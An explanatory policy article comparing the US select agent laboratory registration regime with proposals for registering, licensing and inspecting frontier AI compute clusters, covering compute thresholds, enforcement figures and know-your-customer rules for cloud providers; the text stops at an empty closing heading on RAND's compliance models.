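# Registration and inspection regimes for frontier AI compute clusters

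## High-containment laboratories and AI training clusters: the two things compared

A registration and inspection regime legally requires people who hold something dangerous to tell a public authority what they hold and where, keep a record of it, and let officials in to check. Governments run such regimes for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Since 2023, some writers on AI policy have asked whether governments could do something similar with the computing facilities where companies train their most capable AI models, usually called frontier models.

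The best-studied example in that writing is the US Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run it jointly. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a government list, such as Ebola virus. With some exemptions, nobody in the United States may hold one without the programme's approval.

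### What a high-containment laboratory is

Microbiologists grade laboratories by how much protection stands between the organism and everybody else. The American grades come from a manual now in its sixth edition, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the agency publishes with the National Institutes of Health and first issued in 1984. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises the four levels in GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026):

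- Biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) is for well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and staff work at an open bench in coats, gloves and eye protection.
- BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk, which may cause disease if a worker accidentally inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin, so any step that could splash or raise a mist takes place inside a safety cabinet.
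- BSL-3 is for agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease, and here all the work takes place in the cabinet, with respirators where necessary.
- BSL-4 is for agents that carry a high risk of airborne spread and may cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment; the laboratory is airtight, filters clean the outgoing air, and staff may have to wear a full-body suit.

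High-containment laboratories are those at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (BSL-3 and BSL-4), and there are few of them. In 2022, the FSAP register held 187 entities with BSL-3 laboratories and 8 with BSL-4 laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Some of those were public health clinical laboratories rather than research sites. GAO counts 19 countries plus Taiwan with a working BSL-4 laboratory, and four more countries that are planning or building one.

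CDC describes its biosafety manual as advisory, and each institution chooses the biosafety level for a project after assessing the risk. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which covers only the agents on its list. A laboratory can therefore operate at BSL-3 without being subject to FSAP if none of its organisms is on the list. The distinction matters for AI because a select agent programme for AI would give the state a power to punish developers, whereas biosafety levels for AI would give them only a code of practice.

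### What a training cluster is

A training cluster is made of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so engineers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Each chip computes its share and constantly exchanges results with the rest.

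An AI training cluster can use as much electricity as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts of capacity in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

Because chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100e and projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (earlier xAI), in 2026. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. New Carlisle led by power in November 2026, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity that month. A legal threshold in megawatts would therefore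 rank the sites differently from one in computing speed.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. For weeks and sometimes months, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers. Epoch AI finds that runs for notable models have grown 20% longer each year since 2010. The final values of those numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips to load it can run the model.

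Two measures come up constantly. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the total work in a run, and FLOP/s the speed of a machine. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the arithmetic common in training. Suppose 100,000 of them run for 30 days, about 2.6 million seconds, and sustain 40 per cent of their peak:

10^5 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 s ≈ 10^26 FLOP

On the same assumptions, a machine of 1.4 million H100e would finish that work in a little over two days. A rule based on the size of the run can therefore apply to quite different people from a rule based on the size of the machine.

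The training run that produces a named model comes late in the process. Before it, as Epoch AI describes, companies use computing time to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release. After it, they use chips for inference, running the finished model for its users. An official walking through the hall would see much the same racks during any of these jobs.

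FSAP registers the hazard itself, such as Ebola virus, which is dangerous on the day it arrives. A register of clusters would be closer to registering fermenters than to registering anthrax, because it would list equipment that someone might use to create a hazard. The chips are not dangerous when they arrive, and they may never produce anything hazardous.

A cluster's boundaries are also harder to define than a laboratory's. The current US rule for laboratories, eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, limits a certificate to one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* ranked Colossus 1, with roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, as the largest single coherent cluster in full operation in 2025, but left Google out of the comparison because Google trains across several data centres at once. Epoch AI lists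 SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a rival developer, as its user, so it is not obvious which of them should register it.

### Notification, registration, inventory, inspection

Four tools tend to travel under the one word "registration", though they give an authority quite different powers.

| Tool | What happens | Laboratory version | Possible version for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
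| Notification | The holder reports once that it has the thing | The US count of select agent holders in 2002 | A company reports that it has a cluster above a set size |
| Registration | The holder applies for an entry and keeps it current | An FSAP certificate | An entry on a register of clusters, with or without a right of refusal |
| Inventory | The holder records every item, its place and its keeper | A log of vials and freezers | A list of chips by serial number and site |
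| Inspection | Officials compare the records with what is there | CDC or APHIS visits the laboratory | Officials visit the data centre, or check the chips remotely |

The United States moved from notification to registration within a few months. Under a 1996 rule, laboratories had to register only before they transferred select agents. Congress extended the requirements to possession in 2002, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks of the previous year. According to CDC's *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)*, every facility that possessed a listed agent had to send a one-time notification to the health department by 10 September 2002, the agriculture department by 11 October, or both. The registration that followed required an application in which the facility certified that it met specific safety and security standards.

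Registration is a duty to inform. The holder files its details and carries on, and commits an offence if it fails to file. Under a licence, holding the thing is unlawful until the authority agrees, and the authority can refuse or later withdraw its agreement. By that test, the American scheme for select agents is a licence, though it is called registration. Unless exempt, no one may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate, and a laboratory that loses its certificate must stop using the agent immediately. The distinction would matter a good deal for compute. A government could use a register to find out where the clusters are, while a licence would let it keep one switched off, a much larger power to ask a legislature to grant.

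An inventory is more detailed than either. The register may show that a university holds plague bacteria, while the inventory lists each tube, the freezer it is in, and the name it is held under. Inspectors then check these records against the physical items. But inspectors visit the sites on the register, so all four tools miss an undeclared site, meaning a laboratory or cluster that should be on the register but isn't, unless somebody looks for it.

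### Where the comparison came from

Several people compared AI with biology in the summer of 2023. On 29 June, in *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, the forum user stepanlos (2023) went through the American biosafety manual principle by principle and considered what AI developers might take from each. Stepanlos disclaims expertise in biosafety, and some of the comparisons are strained, such as treating a model's ability to copy itself as the equivalent of infectivity. A stronger point in the post is that people who work with pathogens have an obvious reason to follow the rules, since they may be the first to fall ill, whereas AI developers have no such reason. Guidelines for AI developers may therefore need legal force, even though the biosafety manual works without it.

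*Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (Hadshar, July 2023) surveys the biological rules more broadly. Hadshar spent about 40 hours on it for the consultancy Arb Research, on behalf of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and was collecting research on how standards work.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, had more institutional weight behind it. It has 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a note on the title page warns that not every author endorses every claim. The paper proposes a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, which might go as far as licensing. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk work and raises the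 concern that it would put an excessive burden on the models of 2023.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing, if introduced, might have to cover the development of models as well as their release. Thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it, and companies often use new models internally first. Governments seldom require approval at the development stage, but the paper cites two American precedents, experimental aircraft and (in a single sentence) FSAP, as cases where "an actor is in possession of a potentially dangerous object".

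Anderson-Samways and Acharya expanded that sentence into a full study, *Catching bugs*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in December 2023. They chose biology because its regulators face similar problems: scarce expertise in government, risks that are hard to forecast, rapid technical change, and danger that can arise during research as well as afterwards. They reviewed the literature and interviewed three former CDC officials, all trained in microbiology and with years or decades of experience as FSAP inspectors. One had also been a senior official in a laboratory that FSAP inspects. Two of the three reviewed the report for accuracy.

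Their overall verdict is favourable. From 2003 through 2016, FSAP suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 entities; about 300 were registered in 2016. Between January 2014 and December 2021, CDC's select agent division received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission, judged that 20 did, and refused 8. All three interviewees thought the registration process was effective, although one had a colleague who was facing a year's wait. But the programme works from a list of known pathogens, so it misses newly engineered ones, and it has grown in response to attacks instead of anticipating them.

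The verdict goes further than these figures justify. Ten cases in fourteen years show that inspectors find serious violations and act on them, but not how many accidents or thefts the programme prevented, and there is no comparison group. Three people who spent years working in the programme are well informed about it but not neutral.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also acknowledge that some of their lessons for AI do not rest on evidence from FSAP. Their example is the licensing regime, which AI experts already had reasons to favour and for which FSAP merely provides an interesting model. Yet elsewhere in the study they reason that because FSAP's registration works, an AI licensing regime could work too. The more cautious position seems right. FSAP is good evidence that a government can license research, not just products, and keep doing so for two decades. But its record of laboratory closures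 is little evidence of whether a licence would make AI development safer.

Both works attach the licence to a developer or a model. Anderljung and colleagues' scheme uses a very large amount of computing as a first way to identify which models deserve attention. Putting the duty on the cluster goes a step further. This is attractive because a cluster is big, stationary and hungry for power, so it is harder to hide or move than a model, which is a file.

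Whether the laboratory regime is a sound model for AI clusters depends on three questions. Can a scheme built for a few hundred registrants and a list of known organisms work for machines whose danger depends on what they are computing? What would a complete inventory need, given that chips do not reproduce as bacteria do, but owners can resell them, ship them abroad or rent them out by the hour? And what can the regime still control after a training run, when the hazard is a set of weights that anyone with a copy can duplicate?

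## Deciding what is covered: lists of pathogens and compute thresholds

FSAP covers only the organisms and toxins on its list. Nobody can write a similar list of dangerous AI models in advance, because a model does not exist until its training run is over. Proposals for AI therefore tend to use a compute threshold instead.

### How the select agent list works

The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) had 63 numbered entries as of January 2025. The health department regulates 36, the agriculture department regulates 19, and the two share 8. By law, the health department must consider what an agent does to people, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. It must also review its part of the list at least every two years. According to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the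 reviews go beyond the legal criteria to cover factors such as how long an agent survives in the air and how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it.

Fifteen of the 63 entries, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus and the anthrax bacterium, form a more strictly regulated class called Tier 1. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, traces the class to a 2010 presidential order that singled out the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties or severe economic damage. The first version of Tier 1 had 13 agents. A rule in the Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012), requires laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents to meet physical security standards, assess staff before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

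A laboratory's registration certificate covers only specific agents and activities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), as amended since, a laboratory must get approval before it adds an agent or changes what it does with one. So what a registration covers depends partly on what the laboratory plans to do, which matters for the comparison with AI chips.

The regulations set no minimum quantity for living agents, presumably because a microbiologist can grow a large amount from a single vial. Toxins do not reproduce, and many have a minimum quantity. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, can hold up to 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 mg of ricin without registering. The limit applies to everything under that person's control, so dividing the toxin among several freezers doesn't avoid registration. Even below the limit, anyone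 who passes the toxin on must document who the recipient is and why they need it, and must report suspicious activity. Like toxins, AI chips do not multiply, so a threshold based on quantity makes sense, provided that someone adds up everything under common control.

Several exemptions cover people who come across an agent but don't intend to keep it. A hospital laboratory that finds plague bacteria in a patient's sample needs no certificate if it secures the sample, reports the finding, and transfers or destroys the bacteria within seven days. The rules don't cover dead organisms, and a laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded. If someone later restores the strain's virulence, the rules apply again.

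Changing the list is slow. In March 2020, CDC asked for comments on removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Of the 335 comments it received, 286 supported removing *Brucella abortus* so that researchers could develop better vaccines and tests for livestock. Opponents pointed out that laboratory workers often catch the disease. CDC replied that the disease kills only 1 to 2 per cent of untreated patients, responds to antibiotics and hardly ever spreads between people. The change took effect on 16 January 2025, almost five years after CDC first asked for comments. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the same revision removed two other agents and moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1.

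### Engineered pathogens and Canada's licence

FSAP's rules cover some engineered pathogens, so the criticism that its list misses them is only partly true. The rules apply to genetically modified versions of every listed agent and to genetic material that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses. SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind Covid-19, is not on the list, but an engineered hybrid that adds genes for virulence factors from the earlier SARS virus is.

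FSAP regulates a few experiments as well as the agents a laboratory holds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted experiments* (2005), a laboratory needs approval before it makes those SARS hybrids, puts genes for certain very potent toxins into DNA, or makes a select agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the resistance could make disease harder to control. The laboratory also needs approval to possess the products of these experiments.

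The list does not cover a new organism made from an unlisted starting point. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the worst biological risks fall in this gap and come from pathogens that researchers enhance until they could cause a pandemic. Reviewing the list more often would not solve the problem, because informed experts disagree about how dangerous an organism that no one has yet made would be. At the time of their 2023 study, the United States had separate policies on this kind of research, but they bound only institutions that received federal money.

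Canada requires a licence for potentially dangerous work with pathogens, including newly engineered ones. To get it, an institution must assess the risks of its research, from planning to the use and publication of the results, and show how it will control those risks. Canada also keeps a list of organisms that are subject to stricter rules. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this combination to the American scheme, though they doubt it is close to perfect.

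One weakness of this approach is that applicants, who want the licence, write their own assessments. The system therefore depends on officials with the expertise to judge those assessments, whereas an inspector with a checklist needs less expertise. That may be one reason why several proposals to make FSAP more "risk-based" have failed. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish the reason, but suggest that CDC's inspectors may lack the skills, or that the agency may fear liability if an assessment turns out to be wrong. They also doubt that anyone can reliably assess the most uncertain risks, and suggest that governments may need to slow or pause AI development until assessment methods improve.

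An AI version of the list might name dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a capability test would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, if finding one triggered the duties.

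Governments therefore use training compute as a proxy for capability. Developers can roughly predict it before a run starts, and they have to plan for it anyway. Belfield suggests that developers start by notifying the government of large runs. As models become more dangerous, developers would submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do, and eventually they might need approval. This would be close to the Canadian system, but with a compute threshold instead of a list of pathogens.

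### The thresholds so far

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the best-known compute threshold. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The definition of a cluster is still useful. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) quotes it in full and proposes it as the basis for a national register of large chip clusters. The machines had to be in one data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The networking condition excludes a building full of servers that do unrelated jobs and rarely need to exchange data quickly. The requirement that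 the machines be in one data centre is less useful, because developers can split a training run across sites.

In 2024 Belfield called 10^26 FLOP the emerging standard, but the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can amend the threshold itself. The resulting duties, which include assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, began to apply in August 2025.

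A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, sets much lower limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Several existing models took more training compute than the upper limit allows. By the estimates they cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

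### From FLOP to chips, megawatts and days

These numbers are easier to compare as physical sites. Assume that one H100 peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and that it needs 1.4 kW once its share of the server, network and cooling is included. Assume also that a training run sustains 30 per cent of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The executive order's cluster threshold then works out as follows:

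10^20 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s per chip = 100,000 chips

100,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days

The same arithmetic gives these times for two smaller sites:

| Site | H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | about 7,100 | 540 days | 54 days | 5.4 days | 1.3 hours |
| 50 MW | about 35,700 | 108 days | 11 days | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
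| 140 MW | 100,000 | 39 days | 3.9 days | 9 hours | 6 minutes |

The 50 MW site has just over a third of the capacity at which the order required owners to report a cluster, but it can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under four months. Its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster. A register meant to include every cluster that could complete such a run within 90 days would need a threshold of about 43,000 H100s, or 60 MW.

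Performing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 4,300 chips and 6 MW, and 10^24 FLOP takes about 430 chips. Five chips, fewer than the eight in a standard server, are enough for 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring would begin. A register of 60 MW sites would be a short list of very large buildings, but one with a 10^22 FLOP threshold would have to include individual servers in university departments and would need a very different agency from the one that runs FSAP.

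If the chips sustain 50 per cent of their peak, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the 39 days become 23. The choice of arithmetic matters even more. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the definition that Chaudhry quotes does not specify which to count. With 8-bit arithmetic, 50,000 chips and 70 MW would reach the threshold. A legal definition would have to specify which operations count.

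### Why a fixed threshold ages

The order's cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s was close to the size of the largest sites when the order was new. Epoch AI put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is almost exactly the threshold. It projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, fourteen times as much. A threshold in megawatts would also become outdated as chips improve, because if a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster needs 70 MW instead of 140.

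Training runs grow just as quickly. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. That would mean a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 2,000 times the executive order's threshold. Models well behind the frontier will cross that threshold long before then.

Developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computing, so a dangerous capability that once required a training run above the threshold can later come from one below it. In a 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

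A halving every eight months would cut 10^26 FLOP to roughly 4 × 10^24 over the three years from October 2023 to October 2026. The slow end of the range would give 1.7 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, and the fast end would give 7 × 10^23, which is below the threshold for MIRI's ban. Because the calculation extends a trend beyond data that end in 2023, it is better evidence of how uncertain the threshold is than of where it should be.

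The estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main part of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It did much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, and its performance improves with the computing it uses for each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, a much smaller version released alongside it, almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. They also report OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's claim that the approach is worth a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. A developer's claim about its own product deserves some caution, but even a 1,000-fold gain would make training compute a poor guide to what a model can do.

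Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Belfield wants to single out the few largest runs of the day, so he expects the threshold to rise as computing gets cheaper. To keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, a government would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, to avoid having to keep lowering the threshold. This addresses algorithmic progress, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for, but policing what researchers may study is far more intrusive than counting chips.

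Both problems are smaller for FSAP. Plague bacteria are about as dangerous as they were in 2002, and *Brucella* will not change much if CDC spends five years on it. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 180 in five years.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to large AI companies rather than to models that cross a compute threshold. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this approach with bank regulation, since banks' products change constantly and their safety depends on how the whole firm behaves. Product-by-product approval suits medicines better, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous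 after it leaves the factory.

One argument against compute thresholds is that training compute is hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for the next, and it is unclear whether that work counts. Runs also fail and restart from an earlier point, which complicates the count. If models go on learning while people use them, training has no obvious end. And if a model covered by the law is used to find a more efficient design, it is unclear whether the law should also cover a smaller model built on that design. Regulators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

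The other part concerns risks that no model threshold would cover. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Rules for the whole company can cover its security and staff as well as its models, and they don't require deciding when an updated model counts as a new one.

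The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to split the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such splitting would be easy to spot. They admit that they have no very good answer for what happens if dangerous capabilities spread to much smaller developers.

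The $1 billion spending threshold could also miss developers that train very large models. On the assumptions above, a 10^26 run takes about 93 million chip-hours, which would cost about $185 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer with modest other costs could therefore do several such runs a year and stay below the threshold. This is an argument for combining the tests, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does something similar. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

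Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a cluster big enough for frontier training is much harder to hide than research spending. Companies report their spending in accounts they prepare themselves, and a developer that nobody has heard of doesn't file any. Belfield adds that the chips come from an unusually narrow supply chain. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that the case would weaken if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers learned to train well across scattered machines.

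Much of the criticism of training-compute thresholds does not apply to a register of clusters. A register counts chips regardless of whether they are generating data, repeating a failed run or answering users' questions. The shift towards models that compute for longer before they answer also supports a cluster threshold, since that work needs chips too. The spending test identifies the company that should answer for a model, but it may miss the owner of the machines. Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses, would need both the spending test and a cluster threshold.

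One drawback of registering clusters is that the register also covers much harmless work. Weather forecasters and film studios may own large numbers of suitable chips, and some data centres only run finished models. A government could exempt them on condition that they do no frontier training, much as FSAP excludes a weakened strain until someone restores its virulence. But restoring virulence takes laboratory work, whereas the operator of an exempt cluster could start a training run by loading different software.

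## Registering and licensing laboratories and clusters

A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent has to apply to CDC or APHIS before obtaining it. The laboratory names a Responsible Official, an employee who makes sure the institution follows the rules. The FBI then runs a security risk assessment, essentially a thorough background check, on the Responsible Official and on everyone who will work with the agent. It also checks the institution, unless the applicant is a government agency or an accredited public university, which the programme presumes to have similar safeguards already.

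The applicant must also write three plans. The security plan covers theft, loss and unauthorised access. The biosafety plan covers infection of staff and accidental release, and the incident response plan sets out what staff will do if either of the other two fails. Staff need training specific to their research.

Inspectors from CDC or APHIS then visit. They inspect the building, read the documents, interview staff and fill in checklists based on the American biosafety manual. Some applicants never pass, according to the former inspectors whom Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed. Those that pass receive a certificate, which they must renew every three years through a similar inspection. Inspectors also visit at least once between these inspections, often without warning.

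A significant change to the registration, such as adding an agent, can trigger another inspection. A laboratory that breaks the rules may face civil or criminal penalties and may have its registration suspended or revoked.

### What the enforcement figures show

In its summary of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered entities and 8,902 people with active security risk assessments, or about 39 per entity. It denied access to 18 people and suspended or revoked no registrations. Two entities were working through corrective action plans. The program referred 14 security matters to the FBI and one entity to the agriculture department's enforcement office.

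Suspensions are too rare for one year without any to show that laboratories now behave better or that inspectors have become more lenient. Anderson-Samways and Acharya counted 10 suspensions or revocations from 2003 through 2016 among roughly 300 entities, or about one a year for every 420 entities. At that rate, 230 entities would produce about half a case in 2024, with about a 58 per cent chance of none.

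The 18 denials, about 0.2 per cent of the active assessments, are harder to interpret, because people with an obvious problem in their past may never apply and employers are unlikely to put them forward. The low rate could mean that screening deters unsuitable people or that hardly any unsuitable people want the work, and the figures don't show which.

There is some evidence that the programme deters even people who would have done nothing wrong. One former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that most researchers avoid select agents because of the regulatory burden, and that a professor of infectious diseases had told her so. The number of registered entities has also fallen by about a quarter since 2016. Having fewer laboratories that hold dangerous organisms probably reduces the chance of an accident, but it may also reduce research on vaccines and treatments.

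Banking offers better evidence on deterrence because enforcement there changed abruptly. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that few banks complied before regulators began enforcing the rule in 1985. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. This is only one episode, but it suggests that a register of clusters would need a visible penalty early on, and that some of those affected would try to hide.

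### Who would register a cluster, and what they would declare

Four parties could be responsible for registering a cluster: the owner of the chips, the operator of the site, the cloud customer that rents computing time, and the developer training the model. Sometimes one company fills all four roles, but at Colossus 1 the owner and the developer are different companies.

The site operator is probably the best party to register. It knows what is in the building, can cut off the power, and remains when customers change. California took this approach in AB 1577, a data centre law signed in September 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, the law puts the duty on whoever oversees the daily operation of the whole facility, even if others rent space or keep equipment there. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) similarly registers a university rather than each of its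 professors.

But the operator may not know what its customers are computing, so developers would have to declare their large training runs separately, including where each will take place. If an operator reports selling 93 million H100-hours, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, to a customer with no declared run, the authority has a reason to investigate.

The table sets the steps of FSAP beside a possible licence for a cluster.

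| Step | Laboratory under FSAP | Possible version for a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The institution applies and names a Responsible Official | The site operator applies and names a compliance officer |
| Declaration | Agents and planned work | Chip types and numbers, power, network, owner of the chips, largest customers |
| Screening | Everyone with access to the agent | Everyone who can copy model weights or alter the usage records |
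| Plans | Security, biosafety, incident response | Security of weights and machines, limits on use, incident response |
| Changes that need approval | A new agent or a new kind of work | A large expansion, a link to another site for joint training, a switch from inference to frontier training |
| What the authority can withdraw | Permission to hold the agent | Permission to do training runs above the threshold |

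The row on changes is the difficult one. A laboratory rarely takes up a new pathogen without planning, but cluster operators replace failed chips and take on customers all the time. An authority that had to approve every change would soon have a backlog. Operators could report like-for-like replacements in a routine update, but the three changes in the table would need approval because each could turn a low-risk site into one that can train a frontier model.

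FSAP's three-year certificate would also be too long. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow 35-fold in those three years, and threefold even between yearly forms. The holder would have to report expansions as they happened and perhaps complete a full renewal once a year.

Screening people would be harder for a cluster than for a laboratory, where a person has to enter the building to take material from a freezer. Someone with the right password can copy a model's weights remotely, so the people to screen are the administrators and researchers with that access. Many of them work for the developer and never visit the site.

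Withdrawing a cluster's permission is also less final than withdrawing a laboratory's. A developer that loses permission to train at one site still has its model weights and may be able to continue elsewhere, so the authority would need to suspend the developer as well as the site. The authority should be able to stop training without shutting down finished models that may be running in the same building for millions of users.

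### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Much of this depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. Banks already follow know-your-customer rules, which require them to verify a client's identity, find out who really owns a company, watch for unusual activity and report suspicious cases to the government. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before selling access to advanced AI computing.

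One proposal would require compute providers to identify customers whose total use passes a threshold, measured in FLOP. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at the customer's data or code. A provider would collect the company's registration details, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or exercises substantial control. It would also ask what the computing is for and watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. The government would define high-risk profiles, based on signs such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, and the provider would report customers who match them.

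Rented computing appeals to a licensing authority because the provider can switch it off at any time. Chips are hard to recover once a company has bought them and shipped them abroad.

The main way for a developer to evade the rule would be to divide its work among several cloud companies. Bank customers did something similar when banks had to report transactions above $10,000. They split larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim suggest setting the first threshold at the computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which Belfield estimates at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer would then have to divide a run of 10^26 FLOP among at least six providers to keep each share below the threshold. Dividing a single training run would be awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would be much easier to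 divide up synthetic data generation or hundreds of small experiments.

Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer records, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing the customer's data. They would have to judge the customer's purpose from information such as chip-hours and how the customer wants the chips connected.

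Customer checks also miss companies that own the chips they use. Egan and Heim leave open whether large technology companies should keep the same records on their internal use as on their customers' use. A register of frontier clusters must require these records, because the companies with the most computing power are often both provider and customer.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November about Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The rule addresses a gap in export controls and is narrower than a duty to identify every large customer.

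### RAND's compliance models

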